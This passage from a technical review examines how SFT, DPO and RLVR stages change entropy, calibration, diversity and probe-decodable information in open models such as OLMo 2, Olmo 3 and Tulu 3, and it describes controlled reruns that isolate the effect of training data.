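The difference between a base model and its SFT checkpoint leaves out what the base model already learned from instruction data during midtraining. If midtraining had already made the model's answers more uniform, that difference would understate the total effect of training on instruction data.

Laubrock's results for negated statements may include such a case. The OLMo 2 base model judged them poorly, with a d′ of 0.80, and SFT improved it to 3.36. The Olmo 3 base model already judged them perfectly, so SFT could not improve it. Olmo 3 may have learned the task from its midtraining data, but Laubrock did not test this. OLMo 2 also saw instructions during midtraining, so their presence alone can't explain the difference.

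The Allen Institute saved a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B every 1,000 updates during midtraining. Researchers can measure entropy and calibration at these checkpoints to see whether the changes they attribute to SFT began before it.

### Information lost and information no longer expressed

A model that always writes the same story may have lost the ability to write others, or it may still be able to write them but give them almost no probability. A sample of its answers looks the same in both cases. One way to investigate is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal activations. If the probe predicts the fact correctly when the model answers incorrectly, the activations contain information missing from the answers.

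*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that assign one-word tasks to several names, add distracting words, and then ask for one name's task. OLMo 2 7B made 194 errors in 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The accuracy of a probe on the model's activations rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. On this task, SFT made the correct task easier to extract from the activations and more frequent in the answers, and the later stages changed little.

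The paper also follows an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. With ten names in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510. A probe trained on the base model and then left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, which looks like a large loss of information, but a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from the outdated probe, because training had changed how the network encodes the answer. The paper is inconsistent about the rest, reporting no trend for the retrained probe in one place and a statistically significant fall in another.

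A probe that recovers the right answer from a model's internal state doesn't prove that the output lacks that information. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always answers A, so it is wrong half the time, but its probability for B is 0.12 when A is right and 0.27 when B is right, so one can tell the right answer from the probabilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that, on errors by Pythia-1.4B, a classifier that used the model's last internal state did no better than one that used its output scores. One should therefore examine a checkpoint's full probabilities, not only its top answer or a few samples, before concluding that its output lacks information found in its internal state.

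Laubrock's probes perfectly distinguished true negated statements from false ones in both the base and final versions of OLMo 2 7B. The base model therefore answered poorly because it failed to use information that its activations contained. To find where SFT had changed this, Laubrock then ran two checkpoints on the same prompt and replaced some of one network's activations with the other's.

For authorship, swapping the base and SFT models' activations at the text halfway through the network had no effect in OLMo 2 or Apertus 1.5. Swapping them at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between base and SFT, so SFT had apparently changed how the models use the text. For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, inserting the SFT model's activations at the statement into the base model transferred up to 82% of the improvement. In that case, SFT also changed how the network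 represents the text.

The stage comparisons in both papers have the limits described above. Ravulapalli and Chadha call theirs observational and do not attribute the changes to a particular training objective. Neither paper tests for lost diversity. Retraining, which Xiao and colleagues used to recalibrate DPO checkpoints, would be a more direct test. If a similarly short run on varied stories restored variety on topics it didn't cover, DPO had probably suppressed that variety rather than destroyed it.

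### The entropy of hidden states

Some papers use "entropy" for a property of a network's activations, which can change in the opposite direction from the entropy of its outputs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) records a model's final internal state for many texts and calculates how many directions these states vary in. The formula is the Vendi score's, with each direction's share of the total variance in place of an eigenvalue λ. The result is 1 if the states vary along a single line and higher if they spread evenly over many directions. In Tulu 3.1 8B, whose RLVR stage starts from the Tulu 3 DPO checkpoint, this number rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The paper therefore calls SFT and DPO "entropy-seeking", although Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of the first token falls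 during both of these stages in Tulu 3.

The measure of hidden states concerns variation between prompts, while output entropy concerns uncertainty about a single prompt, so there is no contradiction. A model that gives a different answer to every question, with complete confidence each time, has an output entropy of zero, but its internal states differ widely between questions. A model that assigns "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question has an output entropy of 0.693 nats, but its internal states may hardly differ between questions.

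The model's internal states narrowed during RLVR, and its coverage fell at the same stage. On the AMC-23 mathematics problems, the RLVR model did better than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a single post-training sequence can't show that the narrowing caused the loss of coverage.

### Other sizes and undisclosed recipes

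The stage measurements described here cover models from 1B to 70B parameters. Developers of the strongest models generally do not publish their base models or training recipes, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on those models. How far the results apply to them depends on the kind of result.

Arguments about training objectives should apply at any model size, including the argument that log loss rewards calibration and a right-or-wrong reward does not. The size of a stage's effect, and even which stage has the larger effect, is less likely to carry over. SFT narrowed OLMo 2 more than DPO did at 7B and less at 13B. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SFT raised a 1.5B model's score by 23.2 points and DPO raised it by 17.9, but at 7B SFT raised the score by only 0.6 points and DPO by 8.0.

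Laubrock's pilot experiment is more direct evidence that tests of small models can wrongly predict how a large one behaves. Four commercial models, since superseded, judged the same kind of German chat messages and rated their confidence. The smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked the messages the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.34 depending on the prompt. Most of the post-trained open models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, also ranked them below chance, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69 to 0.90. The comparison isn't exact, because the commercial models stated their confidence in words or numbers, while Laubrock calculated the open models' confidence from probabilities.

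The recipes probably differ in ways that affect diversity. Much of the SFT data for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 comes from other models, some of them stronger, and SFT copies the narrow range of those models' outputs. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy. In the open releases, RLVR, the last stage, changed most measures less than SFT or DPO did. That finding is among the least safe to generalise, because such a developer's reinforcement learning may be much longer. Measuring the Tulu 3 405B checkpoints would extend the range of sizes almost sixfold but would not help with the differences in recipe.

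### Rerunning a stage with one change

Open data and code allow outsiders to do more than compare finished checkpoints. They can repeat a stage, change one thing, and attribute the difference to that change. Banaei and colleagues did this for the whole sequence from midtraining to RLVR in OLMo 2 1B. They wanted to know whether training on a document leaves a detectable trace in the model, and they proceeded as follows:

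1. They loaded the released checkpoint from before midtraining, together with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.
2. They used the published random seed to reconstruct the order of all 12.2 million chunks of training text.
3. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair by coin flip. The chosen documents replaced 0.2% of the chunks, and everything else stayed in place.
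4. They trained on the resulting 50 billion tokens. The Allen Institute's own run with the same seed served as the control.
5. They put both models through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR with the official recipe and with identical data, order and seeds.

They ran the control's post-training stages themselves instead of using the published assistant, so that both models had the same training after midtraining. This required a supercomputer, even for a model with one billion parameters. Repeating pretraining, which uses 80 times as many tokens as midtraining, was beyond their budget.

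The chosen documents became more likely than their partners by 0.0221 nats per token. After SFT, 70% of this effect remained, but it was back to 90% after DPO and 89% after RLVR. DPO did not train on these documents, so it can't have retaught them to the model. SFT may have partly masked the trace without erasing it, or DPO may have enlarged differences in log probability generally. The second interpretation fits another result: the documents became harder to tell apart from their partners at DPO, with the AUROC falling from 0.731 to 0.708. An ordinary comparison of released checkpoints could not have found the effect, because measuring it requires a model that never saw the documents.

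The experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The altered model assigned a higher likelihood to arXiv papers that neither model had seen, by 0.042 nats per token, almost twice the effect of including a paper itself. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the model had evidently become better at predicting such papers in general. Without the matched partners, Banaei and colleagues would have mistaken this general improvement for memory of particular documents. A rerun that adds varied stories to the SFT data would need a similar control, such as an equal number of uniform stories, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of adding more fiction.

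The researchers measured the likelihood of documents, not entropy, calibration or diversity. They plan to release both models after post-training, and anyone could then measure these properties in them. Because the models differ in only 0.135% of their midtraining tokens, the results would indicate how much a tiny change earlier in training affects the differences between training stages.

Smaller experiments can isolate the effect of data with much less compute. Laubrock used adapters to fine-tune three versions of the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data, with three runs of each. One version also trained on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article, another trained on these judgments with random labels, and the third trained on none of them. On new articles, d′ was 4.28 with correct labels, 0.13 with random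 labels and −0.30 without the judgments. On chat messages, d′ was lower with the correctly labelled judgments (−0.58) than without them (0.04), because the features that mark AI news don't mark AI chat messages in the same way. A small part of the SFT data can therefore improve a model's judgment on one kind of text and worsen it on another.

The version without added judgments also had a d′ of −0.12 on textbook summaries, the same as the base model, whereas the official SFT checkpoint had −0.50. The small run did not reproduce the decline that Laubrock wanted to explain, perhaps because it used only 2% of the conversations. A small rerun can help explain an effect only if its unchanged version reproduces that effect.

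For diversity, the most useful rerun would compare one teacher with many, a comparison the Olmo 3 lines leave unresolved. Researchers could train both versions from the OLMo 2 1B base model, using the same prompts and several seeds per version, then apply the same DPO and RLVR to each to see whether the later stages remove any difference.
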